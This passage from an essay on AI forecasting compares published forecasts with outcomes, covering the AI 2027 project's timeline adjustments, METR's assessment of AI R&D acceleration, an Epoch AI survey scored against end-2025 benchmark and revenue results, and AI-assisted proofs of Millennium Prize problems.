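The project's forecasters publish their direct forecasts alongside the model's output. In early 2026, Lifland's forecast for the automated coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's, to allow for mistakes and missing factors. But his forecast for the next major milestone, an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was about 1.5 years earlier than the model's. Together, these adjustments shortened the interval between the two milestones by three years. He thought the model's interval was too long because the model left out AI's effect on hardware research and the wider economy.

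Publishing both the model's forecast and the forecaster's own, with reasons, is good practice because others can later see which did better. The model behind *AI 2027* gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own forecast was 2030. In 2026 he informally judged that 2030 looked closer to right.

Such adjustments are guesses too, and forecasters can make them in the wrong direction. Cotra also adjusted an input in the direction that seemed cautious, which increased her error.

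In mid-2026, the *AI 2027* project estimated that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the pace in its scenario. Progress lagged most on how much AI was speeding up AI research, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the initial size of that effect. A few months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the effect from inside the company. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's AI had been improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Zvi puts this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule, whereas the mid-2026 estimate had it behind.

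Outsiders can't fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even so, a forecaster who treated the mid-2026 reading as settled would have had to reverse it within months.

### Small errors and a large miss on revenue

Short-range forecasts show more clearly how component errors combine. Epoch AI scored predictions about the end of 2025 from a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers.

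| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
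| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The second figures for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified are scores that OpenAI's o3 model reached soon after the survey opened.

The participants did fairly well on benchmarks but greatly underestimated revenue. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Their median forecast of $16 billion implies growth of 3.4 times from the survey's starting figure, while revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. The starting figure was too low by a factor of 1.36 and the growth by a factor of 1.40. These two moderate errors multiplied to make the forecast too low by a factor of 1.9.

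If the errors had gone in opposite directions, the forecast would have been almost exactly right. The participants could not have told from their arithmetic whether the errors would offset each other.

The survey also tested whether people who expected advanced AI soon were better at predicting its near-term progress. Half the participants expected HLMI by 2030. They forecast higher benchmark scores than the other half and were slightly less accurate overall, but the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. One reason may be that much of the disagreement about timelines is about what benchmark scores mean, which scoring benchmark forecasts can't settle. Two people can both expect 40% on FrontierMath by the end of the year and still differ by decades on HLMI, because one thinks benchmarks measure most of what matters and the other thinks they leave out the hardest parts of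 real work.

### Milestones that came early

The largest recent surprise was in mathematics. The seven Millennium Prize problems each carry a $1 million reward, and people had solved only one before 2026. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). In November, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude.

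The experts' 60% doesn't look bad as a yes-or-no forecast, with a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.25 for saying 50%. The timing was much more surprising, because two of the problems were then solved within three months. If the experts had assumed the same risk each year for 15 years, their 60% would imply only about a 6% chance per year. They may have had a different pattern in mind, but a single probability for 2040 doesn't record it.

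Other forecasters were further off. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of this kind around 2054. Todd himself, forecasting on the LEAP panel, gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

He gives two reasons for the low number. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He had also expected finding new ideas to be much harder for AI than solving hard problems with known answers, as FrontierMath requires. Given these assumptions, 7% was a sensible forecast. It was consistent with them but still wrong, because he had underestimated progress in both.

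Many of Todd's other forecasts underestimated progress for a shared reason. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That compromise was reasonable for any single question, but the faster trend continued, so his forecasts were too low on many questions.
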